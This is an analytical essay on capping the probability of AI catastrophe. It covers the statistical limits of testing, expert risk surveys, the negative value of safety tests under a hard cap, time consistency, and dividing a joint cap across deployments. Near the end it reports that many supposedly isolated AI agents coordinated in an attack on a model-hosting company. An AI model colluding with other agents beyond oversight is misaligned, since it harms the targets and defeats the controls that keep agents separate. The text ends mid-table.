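Developers can try to narrow the range of probabilities by testing. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact bound, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

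According to *R-BED*, showing that a failure rate is below 10% takes 29 trials without a failure, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. Showing that a system meets a cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000. For the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, it would take about 3 billion flight-hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

Public safety tests for AI models are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model that gives no harmful answers to those 2,100 prompts could still have a harmful-answer rate of 0.14%, which is 14 times 1 × 10⁻⁴. A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

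Even 30,000 clean prompts would not show that a release meets the cap, because the cap covers a whole year of use. If a model has a billion conversations in a year, the average risk per conversation can be at most 1 × 10⁻¹³. Showing this directly would take 30 trillion clean trials. Most harmful answers do not lead to a catastrophe, so the developer could instead test for harmful answers. The developer would then also need an estimate of how often a harmful answer leads to a catastrophe, which testing the model would not provide.

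The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand test prompts that all miss the same weakness provide no more evidence about it than one would. Attackers also do not choose prompts at random, and when one finds a prompt that works, others can copy it.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses the related problem of how likely the next session is to reveal a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. One of its bounds uses the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once, since many one-off failures suggest that other types have not yet appeared. The experiment drew samples of 3,000 from 4,961 recorded sessions, so the bounds could be checked against the true figure. Using these bounds is better than assuming that the list of known failures is complete. But if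 3,000 sessions reveal no failures, no valid 95% bound can be much below 1 in 1,000.

Engineers met the same limits with software for safety-critical systems. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini look back after 20 years on the methods engineers had, including testing, models of how reliability improves, backup components and good engineering practice. Each method ran into limits as the required reliability rose. Combining several kinds of evidence could support somewhat stronger claims, but did not solve the problem.

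### Estimates of AI catastrophe

Since tests cannot settle the question, developers have to rely partly on expert judgment, and experts disagree widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Their median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% when the audience at a Harvard event answered a similar question, though people who attend such events are probably more worried than most.

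These answers cover all future AI and have no time limit, so they are of little use for judging a particular release. Suppose, very crudely, that the whole risk is spread evenly over 5,000 major releases. The researchers' median then becomes 1 × 10⁻⁵ per release, the mean 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the 95th percentile 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. An average release would meet a cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴ if judged by the median or the mean, but not if judged by the 95th percentile. If there were only 500 releases, each figure would be ten times as high, and only the median would meet the cap. The result therefore depends as much on the guess about the number of releases as on the choice between the median and the 95th percentile.

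Kauk also asked 241 language models the survey question, and their answers agreed much more closely. The mean was 10.2%, and the middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. But this agreement is weak evidence, because the models probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys of experts. Almost a fifth of their explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasts. The answers also varied with the model's price, from about 7% for a typical model among the cheapest to 13% among the most expensive. Averaging all 241 answers would give a developer a precise figure based on little new evidence.

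Discussion among experts does not remove the disagreement either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts with the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Typical ratings of expected harm were similar, but the experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophic outcomes. Experts can estimate the risk from cybercrime partly from past cases, but they have no comparable record for AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

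A more promising approach is to break the risk into steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has each expert estimate every step separately and explain the estimate in writing. The experts then discuss their disagreements and revise their estimates, but they do not need to agree. Critics can see which step most affects the result and challenge that estimate.

The total can still be very uncertain. In the earlier example of a biological attack, the probability of 1 × 10⁻⁴ came from multiplying three estimates. If each could be three times too high or too low, the true probability could be anywhere from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.7 × 10⁻³.

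Experts can also make simple mistakes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked experts how much an AI model would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks. Their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. One expert seems to have overlooked the starting figure and gave an answer that was a third of it. Estimates for unprecedented catastrophes are probably worse, because they lack the long record that exists for cybercrime.

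### Expected value and the size of the loss

The expected value rule is less sensitive to these problems because, if the loss L is fixed, only the mean probability matters. Suppose the release with the possible flaw has a benefit of 100, and L is 200,000. Its expected value is 100 − 8.92 × 10⁻⁵ × 200,000, or about 82. Raising the chance of a flaw from 8% to 10% lowers this by only about 4 units, but it takes the release over the cap.

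However, uncertainty about L can matter more than uncertainty about p. Suppose 90% of catastrophes kill 10,000 people, 9% kill 100,000, 0.9% kill a million, and so on up to a billion. Each of the six sizes then contributes 9,000 deaths to the average, although only about one catastrophe in 100,000 kills a billion people. If each size is instead a fifth as likely as the one before it, rather than a tenth, the largest accounts for about half of the average. Nobody has the evidence to tell these two patterns apart.

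A flaw that makes catastrophe more likely might also make it worse, for example because the developer could not shut the model down. Suppose L is 200,000 if the safeguards are sound and 2,000,000 if they are flawed. The expected loss is then about 162 units, and releasing the model is worse than withholding it. A developer that averaged the two values of L, with weights of 92% and 8%, and multiplied the result by the mean probability would get an expected loss of only 31 units and approve the release. That calculation leaves out the fact that a catastrophe, if it happens, will probably be due to the flaw.

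### Lexical priority and noisy estimates

Under lexical priority, only the order of the estimates matters, so small errors can decide between similar options. Suppose two filtering systems for the same release have true catastrophe probabilities of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the second is worth 1,000 more units of benefit. If estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, the developer will correctly identify the safer system only about 51% of the time, so whether it gets the extra 1,000 units is almost random. But if one system were ten times as dangerous as the other, the estimates would be in the right order about 99% of the time.

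A defender of lexical priority could rank two options only when the evidence clearly shows which has the lower probability of catastrophe, and otherwise call them incomparable. That would give up completeness, one of the three axioms that lexical priority satisfies. The developer would also need another way to choose between incomparable options, most naturally by their benefit.

This can have the perverse effect of letting a developer take more risk when it knows less, whereas a robust cap would require it to take less. Suppose each estimate in the release table could be ten times too high or too low, and options are incomparable if their ranges overlap. The range for withholding is 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁵, which overlaps with the range for every option except unfiltered release. The developer would therefore choose standard release, as it would under the cap. If the estimates could be wrong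 by a factor of fifty, withholding would overlap with unfiltered release too, and the developer could release the model without filters.

It is better to compare the options expert by expert. If every expert thinks withholding is safer than releasing, withholding ranks first, even if their estimates of both risks differ tenfold. Options are incomparable only when experts disagree about their order. This works well for choices such as whether to withhold or release a model, but it would leave many similar safeguards incomparable.

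### Who has to prove what

The reading of the cap also determines who bears the burden of proof. Under the median, critics have to show that a danger is more likely than not before it can stop a release, while under the upper bound the developer has to produce enough evidence to be confident that the risk is low.

Drug regulators take the second approach to side effects that did not appear in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that companies must use the 3/n bound for these side effects, even though it can overstate how common they are. The overstatement can be very large when there are few tests. A developer that tested a harmless spelling checker ten times without a failure could claim only that the checker's failure rate was below 26%.

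No developer could meet a burden this strict for AI catastrophes, because testing could not show that the probability of catastrophe is below 1 × 10⁻⁴, even if the developer withheld the model. Every option would fail, so the developer would have to use the fallback of choosing the option with the lowest estimated probability, which would in practice turn the cap into lexical priority.

If the cap applies to the mean probability, a regulator could compromise by setting a default chance of an undiscovered flaw, such as 10%, and letting developers use a lower figure only if they have evidence for it. In the opening example, that default would give a mean of 1.09 × 10⁻⁴, so the release would fail until the developer had justified its estimate of 8%. The default would be partly arbitrary, but a developer could no longer pass by failing to look for flaws.

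### Choosing a favourable estimate

A developer that wants to release a model could hire several teams of experts and publish only the lowest estimate, or choose between the median and the mean after seeing both. A regulator can prevent some of this by deciding in advance which statistic and which experts to use, and by requiring the developer to publish every estimate.

Honest developers can also underestimate the probability of a catastrophe. Someone who chooses the option with the best estimate tends to choose one whose estimate is wrong in its favour. Kuhn and colleagues list several names for this effect, including the optimizer's curse. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe a similar result for chance constraints. In one problem where researchers could calculate the true probabilities, solutions chosen from a small sample often broke the constraint.

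Suppose a developer builds ten versions of a model, and each has a true catastrophe probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the cap. If the developer's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, each version has about a 16% chance of appearing to meet the cap. If the errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one version passes. Even an honest developer will therefore probably release a model that breaks the cap.

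The expected value rule has the same bias, but small errors cost less under it because it has no sharp threshold.

A stricter limit on the estimates would reduce the chance of a false pass. With ten versions, the limit would have to be about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ to bring that chance back down to 16%. The necessary limit depends on how many versions the developer has tried, so a regulator would need a record of the rejected versions as well as the one submitted for approval.

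## Applying the cap when new evidence arrives

Developers can often learn more about a model before they release it, but under a cap, even a free safety test can leave them worse off.

Suppose releasing a model has a benefit of 100 and a catastrophe probability of 9 × 10⁻⁵, while withholding it has no benefit and no risk. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden flaw, which a free test would reveal. If the test finds the flaw, the probability that release causes a catastrophe rises to 5 × 10⁻⁴, and if it does not, the probability falls to about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵. Their average, weighted by the chance of each result, is still 9 × 10⁻⁵.

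With a cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴, the untested model passes and the developer gets 100 units. If the developer runs the test and the cap applies afterwards, a bad result blocks the release, so the expected benefit falls to 90. The value of information is how much the best plan improves when the decision-maker can see evidence before acting. Under a cap, the developer judges plans by their benefit, so this test is worth −10.

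| | Without the test | With the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit under the cap | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Expected value at L = 1,000,000 | 10 | 50 | +40 |
| Catastrophe probability | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | |

Under the expected value rule, releasing the model untested is worth 100 − 90, or 10 units. After a good test result, release is worth about 55.6 units. After a bad one it would be worth −400, so the developer withholds the model. Testing first and releasing only after a good result is therefore worth 90% of 55.6, or 50 units.

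At this loss figure, a release with 100 units of benefit breaks even at a probability of exactly 1 × 10⁻⁴, so at every probability the two rules agree on whether to release the model. They disagree only about the test. Under the cap, the developer counts the 10 units it might lose but not the catastrophes it might prevent.

### Why free information is usually harmless

A decision-maker who can choose freely can always ignore a test and do what they would have done anyway. Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, use this to prove that the test can't reduce the expected value. The probabilities after the test average out to the probability before it, so ignoring the result gives the same expected value as having no test, and the decision-maker changes their choice only when another option is better.

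In the release example, let V(p) be the value of the best option when the probability of catastrophe is p. Under the expected value rule:

**V(p) = max(100 − p × L, 0)**

V falls in a straight line as the probability rises, then stays flat at zero. Because its graph bends upwards, the average of V over the possible results is at least V at the average probability.

Under the cap, V(p) is 100 up to α and zero beyond it, so a developer whose estimate is just below α has more to lose than to gain from a change in the estimate. It can't ignore a bad result, because the result changes what it is allowed to do. Pozzi and colleagues compare such a rule to police who close a building whenever its estimated probability of failure passes a threshold. An inspection then affects what the police do as well as what the owner believes.

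The value of the test also jumps at the cap:

| Chance of a flaw | Probability before the test | Value of the test under the cap | Value at L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | −10 | 40 |
| 12% | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | −12 | 48 |
| 13% | 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ | +87 | 48 |

At 13%, the developer can't release the untested model, so it has nothing to lose and an 87% chance of gaining permission.

Even a test that reveals almost nothing can have a large effect. Suppose the probability is exactly 1 × 10⁻⁴, and a test has a 99% chance of raising it to 1.0001 × 10⁻⁴ and a 1% chance of lowering it to 9.9 × 10⁻⁵. A developer who looked at the result would lose 99 units on average. Pozzi and colleagues prove that nearly irrelevant information can have any value, positive or negative, up to the height of the cliff.

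In one worked example, a manager must decide whether to repair a structure. A failure would cost her three times as much as a repair, so left to herself she would repair only if the probability of failure were above one in three. The regulator requires a repair if that probability is above 10%. If her estimate is just below 10%, she would pay up to 14% of the repair cost to avoid a free but imperfect inspection, but if it is just above 10%, she would pay up to 56% to have the same inspection.

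### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers noticed this problem in the 1970s. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970) described the expected value of perfect information as an upper limit on what any survey or investigation could be worth. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave a chance-constrained example in which perfect information and a sample both had negative value, and perfect information was worth less than the sample.

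The release example gives the same order when we add a weaker test that catches only half of all flaws and never raises a false alarm. This test blocks the release 5% of the time and is worth −5, whereas a test that catches every flaw is worth −10. A developer that had to choose one would prefer the test that misses half the flaws.

The order can change if "perfect" means something stronger. With a free oracle that revealed whether the release would actually cause a catastrophe, the developer would withhold the model in only 0.009% of cases, so the oracle would be worth −0.009 units. The loss is small, but a negative value is strange for a warning that would prevent every catastrophe. At L = 1,000,000, the oracle would be worth about +90.

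Blau suggested a resolution, but the argument continued for more than a decade. In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), Charnes and Cooper, who had invented the method, restated both parts of the dilemma and objected that Blau had only sketched the connections he saw with wider disputes in statistics.

Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) then broadened the criticism in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*. They compared chance constraints with recourse models, in which the decision-maker acts, sees what happens and then pays for any correction. They argued that a chance-constrained problem can be mathematically equivalent to a recourse problem without being economically equivalent, and called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper (1983), in *Response to "Decision Problems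 Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, said that the critics' example was wrong. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, answered that this point was "only tangential" and did not affect their conclusions.

A recourse model would be useful for AI failures that a developer can correct, for example by withdrawing an AI system that gives bad advice. Nobody can correct a catastrophe that has killed thousands of people, so the recourse model would still need a figure for the loss.

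Others tried to make information behave normally under a chance constraint. Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) considered a decision-maker who can draw a sample before acting, and derived formulas for the sample's value in both kinds of model. It gave the chance-constrained problem a utility function. LaValle's *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* (1987) argued that this changed the problem, so information's normal behaviour in the new problem did not refute Blau. Jagannathan's *Response* offered a counterexample and said that LaValle had relied on a misstated result. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) reviewed the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information under a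 chance constraint.

The release example supports LaValle's general point. The expected value rule with an L of 1,000,000 leads to the same release decision as the cap at every probability, but the test is worth +40 under that rule and −10 under the cap. A utility function can therefore reproduce a cap's decisions and still assign a different value to evidence. A defender of the cap could reply that its purpose is to limit risk, and that nobody should use it to value a test. This is reasonable advice for a regulator, but the developer usually decides which tests to run and bears the loss when a release is blocked.

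### Why lexical priority avoids the dilemma

A developer that follows lexical priority never has a reason to refuse free information. Under lexicographic expected utility, it responds to each test result by choosing the option whose list of expected values ranks highest, so the new choice ranks at least as high as the original one. This remains true when the lists are averaged over all the results.

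Under lexical priority, the developer in the example above would withhold the model whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth nothing. The test matters if every option carries some risk. Suppose the developer must run either the new model or an older one with a benefit of 40 and a catastrophe probability of 6 × 10⁻⁵. Without the test, lexical priority selects the older model. With the test, the developer switches to the new model after a good result, and the overall probability of catastrophe falls to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Under the cap, the developer would choose the new model without the test and switch to the older one after a bad result, so the same test would be worth −6.

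Even when the cap is written as a list, it ranks testing the model below releasing it untested. The first entry, min(α − p, 0), is zero for the untested release. It is also zero after either test result, because the developer withholds the model if the result is bad. The test therefore changes the list from (0, 100) to (0, 90). The argument for lexical priority fails here because the first entry is not an expected value, which is also why the cap violates independence.

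### Applying the cap to the whole plan

A regulator could avoid the negative value by applying the cap once, before the test, to the developer's plan for every possible result. There are two plans to consider:

| Plan | Expected benefit | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| Release whatever the test shows | 100 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Release only after a good result | 90 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Both plans meet the cap, so the developer chooses to release the model regardless of the test result. The test can no longer make the developer worse off, because the developer may ignore it. But if the result is bad, the developer releases a model whose probability of catastrophe is now 5 × 10⁻⁴. If the regulator applied the cap again then, it would have to forbid the release.

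This is a failure of time consistency, the property that a plan which is best at the start is still best when the decision-maker solves the problem again later. In many ordinary problems, where the aim is to minimize expected total loss, a plan that responds to the current situation has this property. *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) shows that plans lose this property when a limit on the probability of a final outcome is added. The limit at the start applies to an average over all possible futures, but the decision-maker still applies the same limit after learning more about which future they are in. Carpentier and colleagues call keeping the same limit a "naive" modelling choice.

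The developer could argue that the regulator approved the plan knowing the possible results. If many developers followed such plans, their average risk would be within the cap. But that average doesn't protect people exposed to a model with a known flaw. Reapplying the cap protects them better, even though it makes the test unattractive to the developer.

### Tests when the probabilities are imprecise

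The case for comparing whole plans is stronger when people can't agree on the probabilities. For cases where the evidence supports a set of probabilities, Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, distinguishes between what information is worth to someone who follows a particular rule for acting on the whole set and how much the usual calculation would vary if the analyst picked different single probabilities from the set.

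Suppose experts put the chance of a flaw anywhere from 5% to 15%, and L is 1,000,000. For any single chance in that range, the test is worth between 20 and about 49 units, peaking at a chance of about 12%. A cautious decision-maker might instead rank each plan by its lowest expected value over the range. Without the test, the expected value of release could be as low as −13, so this decision-maker withholds the model. With the test, releasing after a good result has an expected value of at least 47, so the test is worth 47 to this decision-maker.

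Iskandar shows that the cautious value can also lie outside the range of ordinary values. Suppose one of two safeguards will work and bring 100 units, the other will bring nothing, and the probability that the first one works is somewhere between 10% and 90%. Each safeguard has a worst-case expected value of 10, so learning which one works is worth 90 to the cautious decision-maker. Yet for any single probability, the information is worth at most 50. A developer that reported only one of these figures could mislead readers about a test's value.

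Under this cautious rule, perfect information never has negative value when plans are judged in advance, because a plan that uses it can pick the best option in every case. Iskandar also cites work on dilation, in which new evidence widens the range of probabilities.

Dilation can make a robust cap, which must hold for every probability in the set, block a release that passed before a test. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of a flaw is 10%, so the release passes at 9 × 10⁻⁵. A new test raises an alarm for half of all models, but nobody knows whether alarms are more common for flawed models or for sound ones. Whether or not the alarm is raised, the chance of a flaw could then be anything from 0% to 20%. At 20%, the probability of catastrophe is about 1.36 × 10⁻⁴, so the robust cap forbids the release whatever the test shows. The developer would lose all 100 units by running a test that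 nobody can interpret. A regulator could prevent this by letting developers ignore a test if they show beforehand that nobody knows how to interpret it.

Judging a plan by its worst case can cause time inconsistency too. In an example from *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (Shapiro and Ugurlu, 2018), a decision-maker must buy between one and two units of something, at a price that will turn out to be 1 or 4. Buying one unit at either price has a worst-case cost of 4. So does buying two units at the low price and one at the high price, so both plans are optimal at the start. But if the price turns out to be low, buying two units is wasteful. Similarly, a developer judged only by its worst case could drop cheap safeguards after a good test result, because the worst case would still follow a bad result. Requiring the plan to also be optimal after each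 result would rule this out.

### Carrying the allowance forward

A plan usually depends only on the current state, such as the latest test result. Carpentier and colleagues restore time consistency by making it also depend on the probability distribution over all the states that could have occurred. A developer with a bad result would remember that this result had a 10% chance, and that after a good result the developer would have released the model at a much lower risk. It could then see that its original plan still met the cap on average. In realistic problems, however, the distribution is usually too large to compute with.

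Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, replace the distribution with a much smaller record, which for a single cap is one number, the remaining allowance. It starts at α and can rise or fall with each new piece of evidence, as long as the expected change is zero. For the release, the allowances after the two test results must satisfy:

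**0.1 × (allowance after a bad result) + 0.9 × (allowance after a good result) = 1 × 10⁻⁴**

If the allowance were 5 × 10⁻⁴ after a bad result and about 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ after a good one, the developer could release the model in both cases. The developer could solve the problem again after the test, using the new allowance, and reach the same decision.

The 2022 paper illustrates the method with a dam. The manager sells water for electricity generation over 12 periods and must have at least a 90% chance of ending with 10 or more units in the reservoir. Each period brings an inflow of up to 4 units. If the reservoir is empty with two periods left, even the largest inflows can't refill it to 10, so no plan would meet a fixed 90% requirement. With a moving allowance, the permitted chance of failure starts at 10% and rises to 100% in this case, balanced by lower limits in luckier ones.

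This makes sense for a dam, where the manager has to act even after a drought, but it is harder to accept for an AI release because the allowance rises exactly when the news is bad. The repair makes the developer consistent by permitting a release at five times the original cap. A regulator could forbid the allowance from rising above α after any result, but that would mean applying the cap afresh, and the test would again be worth −10.

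A fixed penalty isn't a complete solution either. Carpentier and colleagues show that a penalty chosen to satisfy the constraint at the start may no longer satisfy it when the decision-maker re-solves the problem later, because the right penalty depends on the starting point. This matters only when the penalty substitutes for a cap. A developer that accepts L as the real size of the loss can keep the same figure throughout, so its plan stays consistent.

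### Does survived risk still count?

A cap that covers a year also raises the question of whether risk already survived counts towards it. Suppose a release has a catastrophe probability of 9 × 10⁻⁵ over the year, spread evenly, and six months have passed without a catastrophe. The developer wants to add a feature that would raise the risk for the remaining six months from 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵. If survived risk no longer counts, the new figure is below the cap. If it does count, the developer has only about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ left and can't add the feature.

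The moving allowance gives the second answer. In the small fraction of futures where a catastrophe has already happened, the allowance has risen to 1. The average must still equal 1 × 10⁻⁴, so the allowance in the other futures has to fall:

**(1 × 10⁻⁴ − 4.5 × 10⁻⁵) / (1 − 4.5 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁵**

A sensible objection is that the risk of the first six months is over and nobody can reduce it now. A second developer that withheld its model until July would be allowed almost twice as much risk as the first for the rest of the year, even though both companies' features would pose the same danger to the public. For this reason, the expected value rule and lexical priority both count only what can still happen.

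If a cap ignores past risk, a developer can start counting again every month, which has the same effect as splitting the year's risk into separate reviews. It could run a risk of 1 × 10⁻⁴ each month, promising every time to withdraw the model for the rest of the year, and reach a total of about 1.2 × 10⁻³ by December. Risk already taken should therefore count towards the cap even if no catastrophe occurred, because the cap is a promise about a whole period. But only future risk matters when the developer weighs the benefits of its next step.

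Going without a catastrophe is also evidence about the model, but it is very weak. If the chance of a flaw was 10% in January, six months without a catastrophe lower it only to about 9.998%, because even a flawed model would almost certainly not have caused one in that time. Reports of near misses would give the developer much more information.

New evidence can also change the estimate of past risk. If a test in July reveals the flaw, the risk in the first half of the year was 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which exceeds the annual cap. If the model is sound, the risk was only 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. Using the revised figures would be more accurate but would give developers another reason to avoid testing. A fairer rule would count past risk against the cap using the estimate the developer had at the time, unless the developer had ignored or hidden evidence.

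### The incentive not to look

In the opening example, the developer would pay up to 10 units, or $100 million at $10 million a unit, to avoid a free test. The developer could report every result truthfully, obey the cap and still decide not to run a test that might block its release.

Pozzi and colleagues mention similar behaviour in an environmental clean-up, where the project took few field samples to minimize the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success. The law can encourage ignorance too. Knowingly exposing others to a risk is recklessness, which usually carries a heavier penalty than negligence, the failure to take proper care. A developer may therefore prefer not to find out how risky its system is.

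The example leaves out some reasons developers have to test, such as avoiding lawsuits and protecting their reputation, and these could outweigh 10 units. But a developer just below the cap with a valuable product has the strongest incentive to avoid testing, and this is the case where the regulator most needs evidence.

The following remedies would change what the test is worth to the developer in the opening example. The last column assumes the developer responds in its own interest.

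| Arrangement | Value of the test to the developer | Resulting catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary test, cap applied afterwards | −10 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cap applied to the whole plan | 0 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Compulsory test, cap applied afterwards | −10 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Untested models presumed to exceed the cap | +90 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fee of p × L, with L = 1,000,000 | +40 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Compulsory testing is the most direct remedy, and Pozzi and colleagues note that some building codes already require owners to collect data. However, the developer still wants the test to find nothing. If the rule requires a test without specifying its sensitivity, the developer can choose the one that catches half of all flaws. This costs it 5 units instead of 10, but leaves the overall probability of catastrophe at 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 4 × 10⁻⁵. The regulator would have to specify how sensitive the test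 must be, and preferably have somebody other than the developer run it. It would also have to keep adding tests as researchers discovered new dangers, because a developer would not want to propose them.

A high enough default chance of a flaw would create a presumption against untested models and so give the developer a reason to test. At 10%, the untested model would pass with a catastrophe probability of 9 × 10⁻⁵, and the developer would still avoid the test. At 13%, the model would fail without a test, but a test that caught only 7% of flaws would bring it below the cap. At 50%, the test would have to catch about 86% of flaws. A high default therefore encourages more and better testing, although it could keep a safe model off the market if no good test exists.

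Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the regulator could also use penalties and subsidies to bring the manager's costs into line with society's. In their example, society considers a failure ten times as costly as a repair. A penalty for failure of about four times the repair cost, together with a subsidy for 30% of each repair, makes the manager choose repairs as society would. The penalties are expected to cover the subsidies. The manager then values information at 70% of its worth to society, and a further payment can make up the difference. Once the incentives match, the regulator no longer needs the limit on the probability of failure.

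A penalty after an AI catastrophe would come too late, and the developer might be unable to pay it. Pozzi and colleagues point out that a regulator can instead charge in advance, in proportion to the probability of failure. With an L of 1,000,000, the developer would pay 90 units to release the untested model and about 44 to release it after a good result, so it would have a financial reason to run the test. The fee must also depend on the developer's share of the benefit. If the developer receives only 30 of the 100 units, a fee of 44 would stop a release that is worthwhile for society. Charging 30% of the full fee would solve this, and the test would still be worth 12 units to the developer.

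Such a fee is the expected value rule in another form, so it requires an agreed loss figure. It also gives the developer a reason to dispute every estimate of p, not only those close to the cap. A flat payment of a little over 10 units for running the test would be simpler, and at this L the test is worth 40 units to society. But the public may object to paying an AI company $100 million to find out whether its product is dangerous.

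A duty to keep reducing risk below the cap, like ALARP, would also require the test here, because running the test gives up 10 units to avoid an expected loss of 50. But the regulator would first have to know that the test existed, and the developer would be most likely to know.

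## Dividing the cap among many deployments

A cap on each release does not limit how many releases there are. If n deployments each cause a catastrophe with probability p, independently of one another, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

With p at 1 × 10⁻⁴, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 9.5% for 1,000 deployments and 63% for 10,000. Ten thousand developers could all comply with a cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴ in a year when a catastrophe was more likely than not. To limit the total probability, a regulator needs a joint cap, which covers all the deployments together, and a way to divide it among them.

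### Adding up the risks

The formula assumes independence, but a simpler limit holds without it. Let N be the number of deployments that cause a catastrophe during the year. The first deployment adds 1 to N with probability p₁ and otherwise adds nothing, so on average it adds p₁. The same goes for all the others, and averages add up even when the deployments affect each other, so the expected value of N is the sum of the probabilities. N is at least 1 whenever there is any catastrophe, so the chance of a catastrophe can't be greater than the expected value of N:

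**P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ**

Mathematicians call this Boole's inequality. When the sum is small, it is very close to the exact figure for independent risks. For 20 deployments at 1 × 10⁻⁴ each, the sum is 0.2% and the exact figure is 0.1998%. For 10,000 such deployments, the sum is 100% but the exact figure is 63%.

A regulator can therefore enforce a joint cap by giving each deployment a share of it, called a risk allowance, and checking that the allowances add up to no more than the cap. This works even if nobody knows how the deployments' risks are related.

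### When deployments fail together

Many deployments have something in common, such as the same model weights, so one flaw can affect them all. Suppose 1,000 deployments each have a catastrophe probability of 1 × 10⁻⁴. The total depends on how their failures are related:

| Relationship between the deployments | Chance of any catastrophe | Average number of catastrophes, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
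| No two can fail in the same year | 10% | 1 |
| Independent | 9.5% | 1.05 |
| Shared flaw | 1% | 10 |
| All fail or none does | 0.01% | 1,000 |

In the third row, there is a 1% chance that the shared weights contain a flaw. If they do, each deployment has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if they don't, the risk is zero.

A common cause makes it less likely that at least one catastrophe happens, but more likely that several happen together. A joint cap on the chance of any catastrophe would give a developer an incentive to run 1,000 copies of one model instead of 1,000 different models, even though a single flaw could then cause ten disasters in a year. Capping the sum of the probabilities removes this incentive, because the sum is the expected number of catastrophes, which is 0.1 in every row. The sum can overstate the danger if all the copies would contribute to the same disaster,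 since it counts that disaster once for each copy. A regulator could deal with this by giving the shared weights one allowance and each deployment a smaller one for its own specific risks.

The sum can also be too low, because it includes only the dangers that somebody has estimated. Suppose the cap is 1 × 10⁻⁴, and 1,000 AI agents each have a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe alone, which adds up to the whole cap. If there is also a 5 × 10⁻⁴ chance that they cause one by working together, the total could be six times the cap, and testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the extra risk. According to the evaluation group METR, hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, so developers can't safely assume that separate agents act independently. A joint cap should therefore include a separate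 estimate of the risk from agents working together.

### Twenty releases under one cap

Suppose a company has 20 models, each with the five options in the release table, and a joint cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the year. The simplest division gives each model an allowance of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Restricted release needs 2 × 10⁻⁵ per model, so the company has to withhold all 20 models. It gets no benefit and leaves four fifths of the cap unused.

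An unequal division is much better. If the company gives four models restricted release and withholds the other 16, the total is 4 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ + 16 × 1 × 10⁻⁶, or 9.6 × 10⁻⁵, and the benefit is 240 units. A fifth restricted release would break the cap. Other combinations do worse because restricted release brings the most benefit for its risk. Compared with withholding, it yields about 3.2 million units of benefit per unit of added probability, while monitored release yields 1.6 million and standard release 1 million.

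| Rule | What happens to the 20 models | Total benefit | Sum of catastrophe probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint cap, equal allowances | 20 withheld | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
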